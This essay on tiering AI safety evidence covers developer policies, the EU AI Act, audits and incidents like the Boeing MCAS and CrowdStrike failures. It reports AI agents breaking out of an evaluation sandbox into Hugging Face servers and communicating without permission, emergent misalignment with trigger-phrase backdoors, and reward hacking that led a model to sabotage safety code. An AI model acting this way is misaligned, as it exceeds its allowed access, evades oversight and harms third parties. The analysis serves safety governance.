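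This is a sensible way to decide where strong evidence is needed. 日本時事新聞 quotes the company as accepting that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. The company therefore needs its best evidence at that stage to show that the isolation works, and engineers understand isolation much better than they understand models. The software firm could do the same by testing its coding agent on invented customer records in a sealed environment. As long as the seal held, the firm would need hardly any evidence that the agent itself would not leak data.

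Once a model leaves isolation, safety depends more on its alignment, which nobody can prove and tests measure poorly. Exposure is also greatest at this point, because the model has the most users and the most varied tasks. OpenAI adds classifiers and monitoring for this reason, but stage reviews can't make the evidence about alignment stronger than the available methods allow.

### Why Anthropic gave up fixed levels

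Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A more dangerous model would belong to a higher level, and each level had a list of required controls. These levels resembled the safety integrity levels (SILs) of older industries. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses ASLs only to describe protections Anthropic already has. For future models, the policy describes the argument a developer should be able to make and leaves open how to make it.

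Anthropic loosened its testing commitments in steps. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its capability tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. Developers would instead have to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic also dropped a rule requiring a sixfold safety margin in computing power, because its tests could not support such a precise figure. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left staff too little time to improve the tests. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

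Anthropic took the final step in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and concluded that a specific list of controls for future models was "overly rigid". The standards committees that wrote SIL tables had decades of experience with similar equipment, but nobody knows which controls will work against abilities that no model has yet.

By then the thresholds were also becoming hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but explained in a log of changes to the policy that such judgements were getting harder and more subjective. The company had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company has sometimes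 treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Both practices put the burden of proof on the developer, much as the British rule on reasonably practicable precautions does.

Replacing lists of required controls with arguments makes outside scrutiny harder. Anyone with access can check whether a company has installed a control, but the strength of an argument is a matter of judgment. Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the arguments of all frontier developers, probably through regulation.

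### How the demanded argument grows

The policy has four capability thresholds. At each, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer should be able to make a strong argument for safety:

| What the AI system can do | What the developer should argue | What the argument will probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Safeguards that are hard to get around reliably, and precautions against opportunistic theft of the model |
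| Replace the rare specialists needed to design new weapons | The same is true of well-funded teams | Similar measures, strong enough to resist well-funded attackers |
| Commit sabotage while people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets | AI systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe | At first, mainly evidence of limited ability; later, restrictions, monitoring, code review and evidence about the model's tendencies |
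| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Neither states, nor company insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe | All of these measures to a higher standard, and a check on whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence |

In the first two rows, the main threat is a person, and the second row needs a stronger argument because its attackers have more money and skill. For that row, Anthropic suggests security close to the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

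The third row concerns the model's own behaviour. When sabotage is only just plausible, Anthropic accepts a fairly simple argument that the model isn't capable enough to carry it out. For example, a developer might show that the model's attempts at sabotage in tests are clumsy and that reviewers always notice them. As the model improves, this argument fails, and the developer has to show that the model has few opportunities for sabotage, that monitors would catch it, or that the model has no tendency to deceive. The last is an absence claim, which is the hardest kind to support with tests.

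At the fourth threshold, the evidence itself becomes suspect, because AI systems might by then do much of the research behind a risk assessment and also be good at deception. Anthropic therefore calls for "very high evidentiary standards". The software firm would face a smaller version of this problem if it let the coding agent write the tests for data leaks. A hundred passes would be poor evidence, because a deceptive agent could have written tests that miss its leaks.

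Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost, or if AI contributes to a dramatic acceleration of progress, to roughly double the normal rate. If a year's progress is normally equivalent to using nine times as much computing power, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 81 times as much (9 × 9). In July 2026 the company clarified that a constant rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. OpenAI's Critical threshold for the same danger requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, so a model could trigger the strongest demands at one company but not the other.

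### What Anthropic has promised to do

The arguments in the table are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic aims to follow them but says it cannot commit to doing so alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

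Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a model above the fourth threshold but cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is when every competitor at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. To judge either situation, Anthropic needs information about its competitors that it may not have, so the policy could still allow the upward drift in risk that Campos and colleagues feared.

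In return, the company must publish more. Every three to six months it releases a risk report that describes the dangers, the evidence and the safeguards, and explains why the benefits justify any remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated officer approve the report. It then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company. They must approve it only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other developers would create much of the risk anyway.

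An outside review is required if the report covers a model above the fourth threshold and the public version omits information readers need to assess the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. About once a year, a separate third party checks whether the company has followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

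Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems. The company leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Those harms may still get a lot of attention, but the catastrophic-risk policy does not require a structured argument about them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels. It extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. It also set a level for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI does not track in its Preparedness Framework.

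### Does the evidence support a low-risk claim?

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is a useful test of this system. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In the October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that this was probably true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

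The reviewers thought the report fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment confidently. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion about the risk but trusted the safeguards too much.

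This fits the third row of Anthropic's table, where evidence of limited ability is enough at first. An argument from limited ability is legitimate and often the easiest to make, but it stops holding as models improve, and the developer then needs evidence that takes much longer to produce. If METR is right, Anthropic has to improve its methods for detecting misalignment while the old argument still holds. A policy that requires better evidence only once a threshold is reached gives developers little reason to start that early.

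Capability thresholds also encourage companies to start safety cases late, a practice that Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise in frontier AI. A company trains a model, measures what it can do, and then looks for a safety argument that fits the results. OpenAI's plan to require safety documents before training continues would partly address this criticism. It would do more if OpenAI could use the documents to change what a model is trained to do and which tools it can use, as well as to decide whether training may proceed.

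### What regulators demand

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and safety components in regulated products. Some other systems, such as chatbots, only have to make clear that people are dealing with AI, and most remaining uses face few or no new duties. A coding agent for ordinary business software would normally fall outside the high-risk class.

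Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and show that their systems are accurate and robust. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, providers assess their own compliance. Outside bodies are more involved in assessing some biometric systems and products that already need independent approval, such as many medical devices.

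The bans have applied since February 2025. The Act originally set start dates of August 2026 for most high-risk duties and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The Act treats general-purpose models separately, since nobody can list all their uses in advance. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that total in about 12 days. Developers of such models must evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

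Training compute is a crude measure of danger, because a better training method can produce a more capable model with fewer operations. But a developer can calculate it before training begins, without running tests that a model might recognise or deliberately fail. OpenAI's thresholds do not depend on training compute.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet these duties and those of a Californian law, and it sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the company's own *Preparedness Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a model caused a computer failure as costly as CrowdStrike's, which did more than $5 billion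 of damage, the harm would be well above the first threshold but far below the second.

The legal framework OpenAI wrote for regulators also covers more kinds of danger. Besides cyberattacks and weapons, OpenAI assesses harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. The middle of its three loss-of-control tiers includes the ability to insert hidden flaws that survive expert review. The framework therefore covers sabotage, although OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

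OpenAI has no settled tiers for manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release deals with many of these risks better than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable for influence campaigns, which may involve hundreds of accounts posting messages that look harmless individually. But monitoring only helps if someone can stop the campaign in time. A false story that spreads two days before an election may do most of its damage before investigators have connected the accounts.

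American states regulate mainly by requiring companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. How much these audits establish will depend on the access auditors get, which Seth and Sankarapu found too limited for many of the claims regulators care about.

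### Grading the audit instead of the danger

An audit deserves much more trust if the auditor spent a year inside the company with access to its models, records and staff than if the auditor reached the same verdict after a week of reading documents the company selected. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, in which auditors continuously verify a company's claims using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

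An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how much confidence an audit deserves, regardless of what the auditors examined or found, though its name makes it easy to confuse with a SIL. In principle, a company could commission an AAL-4 audit of its chatbot's politeness and an AAL-1 audit of its defences against sabotage. An AAL-4 audit could also establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards were bad.

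The levels therefore don't determine which properties deserve expensive evidence, but a regulator that has already decided could use them, for example by requiring AAL-1 for moderate dangers and a higher level for the gravest ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Their recommendation links the level to the developer's position in the industry, and only indirectly to any particular danger.

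OpenAI's pilot with four outside organisations has some features that a demanding audit would need. OpenAI has set up a secure workspace on its premises and published procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and talking to employees. But the pilot's short projects are far from the continuous verification of AAL-4.

### What triggers evidence, and who judges it

The schemes differ most in what sets off a demand for better evidence and in who decides whether the evidence is good enough.

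| Scheme | What triggers more evidence | Who judges it | What it leaves to other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework and stage reviews | A capability threshold or a move to a new stage | Company leaders, with oversight by a board committee | Harms below its definition of severe |
| Anthropic's policy | A capability threshold | The chief executive and a designated officer, with outside review in some cases | Harms short of a catastrophe |
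| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The purpose of the system | Usually the provider | Uses that are not on the list |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Mainly the computing power used in training | The developer, supervised by the Commission | Less capable models |
| Illinois law | The size of the developer | Independent auditors, from 2028 | Smaller developers |
| AI Assurance Levels | A need for more confidence in an audit | Outside auditors | The choice of what to audit |

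Under the two company policies, the people who would have to pay for better evidence also decide whether a model has reached the threshold that requires it, so they have an incentive to find that it falls just short. OpenAI held back work on Astra and then gave it the highest designation, which is evidence that companies sometimes decide against their immediate interests, but outsiders can't tell how often companies have made the opposite choice in borderline cases. Triggers such as training compute and developer size are harder to manipulate but follow the danger less closely.

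Requiring strong evidence also leaves open which kind developers should provide. Anthropic mentions interpretability only among its plans for the fourth threshold, where researchers would use it alongside behavioural tests and try to fool their own auditing methods. Elsewhere in its table, developers can choose among restrictions, monitoring, capability tests and other evidence. This flexibility is useful while the methods are immature, but it also lets a developer choose the cheapest evidence its own reviewers will accept.

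Any scheme based on catastrophes deals poorly with harms that are individually small but very common. Suppose an AI assistant gives slightly wrong tax advice that costs 50 million people $20 each. The total loss is $1 billion, but it is spread across millions of separate conversations, so it would probably not count as a single incident under OpenAI's legal framework. It also wouldn't meet the company's own definition of severe harm. The EU's list of high-risk uses covers some widespread harms, such as unfair hiring decisions, but only for uses lawmakers anticipated.

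Most of the software firm's worries fall into the same gap. A leak of its customer database would be a disaster for the firm and might breach privacy law, but it would be far too small to cross any of the catastrophe thresholds. Even if the AI company has spent millions of dollars on evidence that its model won't help anyone build a weapon, the firm still has to find out for itself whether the coding agent will send a customer's records to the wrong address.

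## What goes wrong when a property is put in the wrong tier?

A developer that puts a property in too high a tier spends extra money and time, but if the tier is too low, the property can fail for months before anyone looks, and by then people may have been hurt. Investigators have described in detail some of the ways companies have made this second mistake.

### Underestimating what a model can do

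In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models were supposed to stay cut off from the internet, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The immediate consequences were limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more harm.

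OpenAI already monitored many of its large training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, which it considered its riskiest workloads. It did not monitor these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system after the break-in, when it knew what to look for.

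Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already pointed to this level of ability. Epoch AI made this argument after the event, but based it on evidence from before it.

OpenAI misjudged both the agents' ability and the danger of giving them tasks they might be unable to solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. Agents that were stuck rarely gave up, and some turned to increasingly risky shortcuts. Anyone who graded the evaluation only by the model's hacking ability would have missed this danger.

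OpenAI also had several chances to correct its mistake. In late May one of its teams saw an agent communicating without permission and others reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. The managers who handled a related incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the evaluations resumed after repairs. The old rules evidently left too much to whoever was on duty, and OpenAI is now writing clearer ones about when to escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop or restart a run.

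Leaving the evaluations unmonitored saved little compared with the cost of the investigation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cites experts who estimate that the investigation used $4 million to $15 million of computing. At an overhead of about 20%, that money would have paid for monitoring evaluations that cost $20 million to $75 million to run. This comparison leaves out the delays to OpenAI's research.

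### Adding duties after the rating is set

The larger engines of the Boeing 737 MAX tended to push the aircraft's nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added a function called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". That rating determined which safety requirements the design had to meet.

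MCAS originally worked only at fairly high speeds. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect, and its largest single movement grew from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. JATR (2019), a review by aviation authorities from several countries, describes this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

Boeing reconsidered MCAS's "major" rating after revising the system in March 2016. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and Boeing kept the rating. But the simulation reproduced only the tail movement. It did not include a faulty sensor, which in a real flight would trigger MCAS and several confusing warnings at once. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and follow the right procedure.

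On 29 October 2018, after a sensor fault on a Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew repeatedly countered it before losing control, and all 189 people on board died. A similar fault on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March led to the deaths of another 157.

A second review is therefore little use if it relies on the same assumption that kept the first rating low. Suppose the software firm puts "correct code" in a low tier because an engineer reads every change. The firm should record that reason next to the rating and periodically check how long engineers spend reading. If they approve 300 lines in 20 seconds, the reason no longer holds, even though the official procedure hasn't changed.

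News of the change to MCAS also failed to reach people who needed it. Boeing did not submit certification documents about MCAS's increased power to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Test pilots at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about the increase, but the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

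### Overlooking a part that everything else depends on

The file that caused the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024 contained data, so the company tested it less thoroughly than its programs. Shaw uses the case to argue that data matters as much as code, although developers validate it less often.

CrowdStrike's own root-cause analysis, published that August, explains how a data file could crash a computer. The file contained a rule that used 21 values, but the program that read it supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing value, it read outside its permitted memory and failed, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. Earlier rules had accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program had never needed to look for it. A mistake in the automatic checker let the file through, and CrowdStrike sent it to its customers without trying it on a small group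 first.

A file needs the same standard of evidence as the most dangerous thing it can cause a program to do. If the software firm pays for a guard proved to block messages to unapproved addresses, but lets any employee edit the list of approved addresses, the list is the weakest part of the protection. The firm should require a second person to approve each new address, which takes a minute and needs no proof.

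A language model's standing instructions also look minor, because they are text that someone can edit in moments. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, a firm that edits its agent's instructions after testing should assume that its test results may no longer apply.

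### Treating linked properties as separate

A developer who grades properties one at a time assumes that a failure in one leaves the others intact. Experiments on emergent misalignment cast doubt on this assumption. In these experiments, training a model to behave badly on one narrow task makes it behave badly elsewhere.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a programming assistant supplied code with a security hole and did not mention it. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, some of them in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

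When the researchers altered the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the model gave almost no misaligned answers. The change therefore seems to have depended on the assistant quietly harming someone who trusted it, not on insecure code alone. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. Without the phrase, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

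Other groups have since found the same effect with different training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers also reproduced the effect and found that training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

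Later in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment that was closer to ordinary development. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and when the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

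The Hugging Face break-in may involve a similar link. OpenAI found that agents had cheated more and more during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The company says only that this may have contributed to the model's later behaviour. A developer that treated cheating on training tasks as a minor quality problem and break-ins as a serious security problem could have missed the connection.

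Grading properties separately still makes sense despite these results, because most answers in the original experiment were harmless and a leak still does more harm than an insult. But the results mean that a developer should retest every property after further training, even if the training concerned only one. A failure in a property left to heuristics should also make the developer more suspicious about those given expensive assurance. If the coding agent starts to hide failed tests from engineers, the firm has a reason to look for planted flaws.

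The link can also save money. If a model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time, about 15 independent answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 6%, it takes about 50. The software firm can't afford a full audit for covert sabotage after every update, but it can ask 50 questions. It would learn little from a clean result, though, if the model misbehaves only when it sees a trigger.

### Letting the company that benefits choose the tier

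The company that builds a product usually proposes its tier, and a low tier saves that company money. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" at the FAA because Boeing presented it as a modification of an existing system. The FAA relied on manufacturers to say which changes were significant, according to the inspector general's final report, quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*.

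OpenAI seems to have faced similar pressure. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes part of a *New York Times* report about two employees who had warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. If so, underestimating the model was not the whole explanation, though outsiders can seldom tell whether a company underestimated a model by honest mistake or because it was convenient.

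The EU AI Act lets providers make this choice for some systems on its high-risk list. A provider can avoid the strict duties if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk, for example because the system only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. A program that puts job applications into a standard format might qualify. The Act never exempts systems that profile people, so it would not exempt a program that scores applicants on their personal qualities. The provider might still be tempted to claim that the scoring only prepares material for a human decision.

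The provider must record its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show the record to the authorities if they ask. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, which would make doubtful exemptions harder for outsiders to notice.

An outsider could choose the tier instead, but outsiders are often slow and know less about the product. The 737 MAX is evidence both for oversight and for this objection to it, because the FAA engineer had the authority to question the assessment but did not know the facts. JATR recommended examining whether the FAA could make its system of delegating work to manufacturers less bureaucratic, so that it would not stifle communication. AI models also change faster than aircraft, so a regulator that took six months to classify a model might finish after the developer had replaced it.

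A reasonable compromise is to let developers choose the tier and have outsiders check a random sample of the low-tier choices. Suppose a wrongful exemption saves a provider €100,000 and the fine is €1 million. If the authorities check one exempt system in 20 and always recognise abuse, the expected fine is only €50,000, so cheating remains profitable until they check more than one in ten. That is still far less work than classifying every system themselves, though they would need enough access to judge the cases they picked.

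Inside a company, someone other than the person with the deadline should approve putting a property in a low tier. At the software firm, that could be whoever answers customers' privacy complaints.

### What the heuristic tier still needs

A developer that puts a property in the heuristic tier accepts weaker evidence before release, so it needs a way to find out if that decision was wrong. During limited internal use of an earlier model that worked on its own for long periods, OpenAI staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI concluded that developers must combine testing with close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause a model or return to an earlier version.

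Regular sampling takes less work than the other duties. Suppose an update causes the coding agent's invoicing program to get 5% of invoices wrong. Staff who check 20 random invoices a week would have a 64% chance of finding a wrong one in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks.

Sampling misses rare failures, so the firm also needs reports from the customers and engineers who come across them. Reporting a problem should take no more than a minute or two, and a named person should read every report. That person must have the authority to act or direct access to someone who does, because OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs and the information still did not lead to a timely response.

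The firm must also be able to undo the damage. It should keep the previous version of the program ready to restore, know how to correct invoices already sent, and have someone practise both before they are needed. If the firm can't undo a failure, it has lost one of the main reasons for accepting heuristic evidence.

A low-tier assignment should expire after a set period, perhaps six months, or sooner if the AI company updates the model. People will ignore the expiry date unless it has a consequence. For example, the agent could automatically lose the relevant permission unless somebody reviews the evidence and renews it.

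Finally, the firm should write down in advance what would move a property to a higher tier. For a property of the coding agent, the triggers might be:

- the agent gets a new tool, a new permission or access to a new kind of data;
- the number of tasks or users doubles;
- failures in the weekly sample exceed a stated rate;
- a related property fails;
- the reason for the low tier turns out to be false.

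The document should also name who can stop the agent and who can restart it. Written triggers matter most when stopping is inconvenient. The OpenAI staff who received the June alert had to decide on the spot whether to halt an evaluation that other people were waiting for. A rule requiring a halt after any unauthorised internet access would have spared them that decision. Such a rule would also cause some unnecessary halts, so the firm should choose triggers it is willing to act on.

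OpenAI has since made monitoring a minimum requirement. By November 2026 it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Its research vice president, Amelia Glaese, told reporters in August that other requirements still depend on risk, according to eWeek. This division is sensible because a developer that does some monitoring of every workload depends less on guessing correctly which ones are dangerous.

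### Should developers choose the higher tier when unsure?

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so it slowed development and strengthened the model's safeguards before it had a firm answer. The next month OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. The caution was justified in this case, but we can't estimate from one success how often such caution would be wasted.

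The best argument for choosing the higher tier when in doubt is that wrongly choosing the lower one is usually worse. An unnecessary review costs a known amount, while a missed danger can do far more harm, and other people may suffer it. The rule also gives companies less reason to stay ignorant, because a company that wants the lower tier has to produce evidence for it.

If every doubtful property goes into the top tier, the properties that clearly need expert review have to wait longer. Suppose a company has 10 properties that clearly need expert review and 30 doubtful ones. Each review takes 80 hours, and the company's experts have 1,600 hours a year. They could review the 10 clear cases in six months. If all 40 are reviewed in random order, the work takes two years, and on average five of the clear cases are still waiting after the first year.

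When OpenAI raised its security requirements in August, a significant number of Astra workloads had to stop and wait for engineers to move them into stricter environments. The company moved safety and alignment work first. Any workload moved unnecessarily would have taken engineers' time away from the workloads that needed the stricter environment.

Reviewing a property that might not be serious can be a bad choice even if the review would prevent more expected loss than it costs, because it may take the place of reviewing a property that everyone knows is serious.

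A developer can avoid much of this trade-off by tightening restrictions before it gathers more evidence. OpenAI immediately gave Astra isolated testing environments and restricted its access to tools and networks while it continued to assess the model. The software firm could do the same on a small scale. If nobody knows whether its error logs contain customer data, it can block the agent from reading them today and have an employee check a few hundred entries this week. If the employee finds customer data, the logs need the same protection as the database. If not, the firm can restore access until a set date and check a sample of entries each week, without consulting the experts.

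## How would the choice come out for one system?

The software firm can now work out which evidence to buy for its coding agent. The amounts in this illustration are invented. The firm has $500,000 a year to spend on assurance. It has more customers than in the earlier examples, so a leak costs about ten times as much.

The firm expects one leak every five years at $5.05 million each, or $1.01 million a year. For covert sabotage, it guesses one failure in 100 years. A planted flaw would do $100,000 of harm a day for the 200 days people need to find and repair it. It would also do $50 million of harm that nobody could undo, mostly to customers who run the firm's software. The loss formula gives

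0.01 × ($100,000 × 200 + $50,000,000) = $700,000 a year.

For the other three properties, the firm assumes a yearly loss. The table ranks the firm's options by how much loss each dollar prevents. Losses, costs and savings are in thousands of dollars a year.

| Property | Expected loss | Option | Cost | Saving | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak of customer data | 1,010 | Exhaustive check of permissions | 200 | 909 | 4.5 |
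| A working emergency stop | 400 | Proof and drills | 100 | 360 | 3.6 |
| No covert sabotage | 700 | Independent review of critical changes | 150 | 420 | 2.8 |
| Correct code | 200 | More tests | 50 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Polite replies | 10 | More tests | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |
| No covert sabotage, after the review | 280 | Interpretability audit | 400 | 84 | 0.21 |

The top four options cost exactly $500,000 and save $1.789 million. Politeness stays heuristic because spending $20,000 to prevent $5,000 of harm would be wasteful at any budget. The permission rules and the emergency stop, both ordinary software, are the two properties that get expensive assurance. Sabotage would do the most harm per failure, but it gets a review that provides no guarantee, and it accounts for more than half of the remaining $531,000 of expected loss.

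Ranking by saving per dollar can go wrong when the firm has to buy each option whole. With only $400,000, a firm following the ranking would buy the permissions check and the emergency stop, have too little left for the review, and buy the code tests instead, saving $1.369 million. If it skipped the work on the stop, it could afford the check, the review and the code tests, and save $1.429 million. Six options allow at most 64 combinations, so the firm can compare them all in a spreadsheet.

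### Is the data-leak figure plausible?

The assumed cost of a leak is close to the average in a survey of 602 organisations that had suffered a breach. IBM (2026) reports an average of $4.99 million, and the law firm Alston & Bird gives the survey's American average as $11.5 million. The survey included only breached organisations, so these averages can't be used to estimate how often breaches happen.

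Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), which analyses public records of security incidents, is a better source for frequency. It estimates that a typical organisation has a 9.3% chance of at least one significant incident a year, or 8.4% in the information sector. The firm's guess of one leak every five years from the agent alone therefore looks too high. At 8.4% a year and IBM's average cost, the expected loss would be $419,000 a year. The permissions check costs $200,000 and would still save $377,000. It would cost more than it saves only if the expected loss from leaks were below $222,000.

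The loss could well be that low, because the cost of an incident varies enormously. Cyentia Institute reports a median loss of $603,000 and a mean of $14 million. Multiplying these by the 9.3% chance of an incident gives $56,000 a year for the median and $1.3 million for the mean. The mean is the right figure for an expected loss, but a few very large incidents dominate it, and most firms are too small to have an incident that large.

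The type of incident matters even more. Accidental disclosures and misuse by insiders now have a median cost of $6,900, compared with $1.3 million for intrusions. The firm may lose little if the agent mistakenly sends one customer's file to another, but it could lose millions if an attacker tricks the agent into handing over the database. The permissions check therefore seems worth buying mainly as a defence against attackers.

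These surveys count costs to the breached company. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, about 63% of the average cost IBM reports goes on detection, escalation and lost business. The surveys include customers' fraud losses only where the company has to compensate them, so the firm should add an estimate of the rest.

The check may also prevent less than 90% of the loss, since an agent can leak data through a channel that the rules allow. IBM found that the most common causes of breaches targeting AI models or applications were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%). Permission rules are also part of the software around the model, so 50% may be more realistic than 90%. At 50%, the check would save $505,000 and still be worth buying.

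Catching leaks sooner is a poor substitute for preventing them. According to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost an average of $5.65 million, while shorter ones cost $4.32 million, about three-quarters as much. Part of the difference may be because the slow cases were harder to begin with.

### Are the sabotage figures plausible?

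The estimate of 200 days to find and repair a planted flaw may be slightly optimistic. SecureWorld reports that organisations in IBM's survey took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. Using that total of 247 days raises the expected loss from sabotage only from $700,000 to $747,000, because most of the harm is irreversible.

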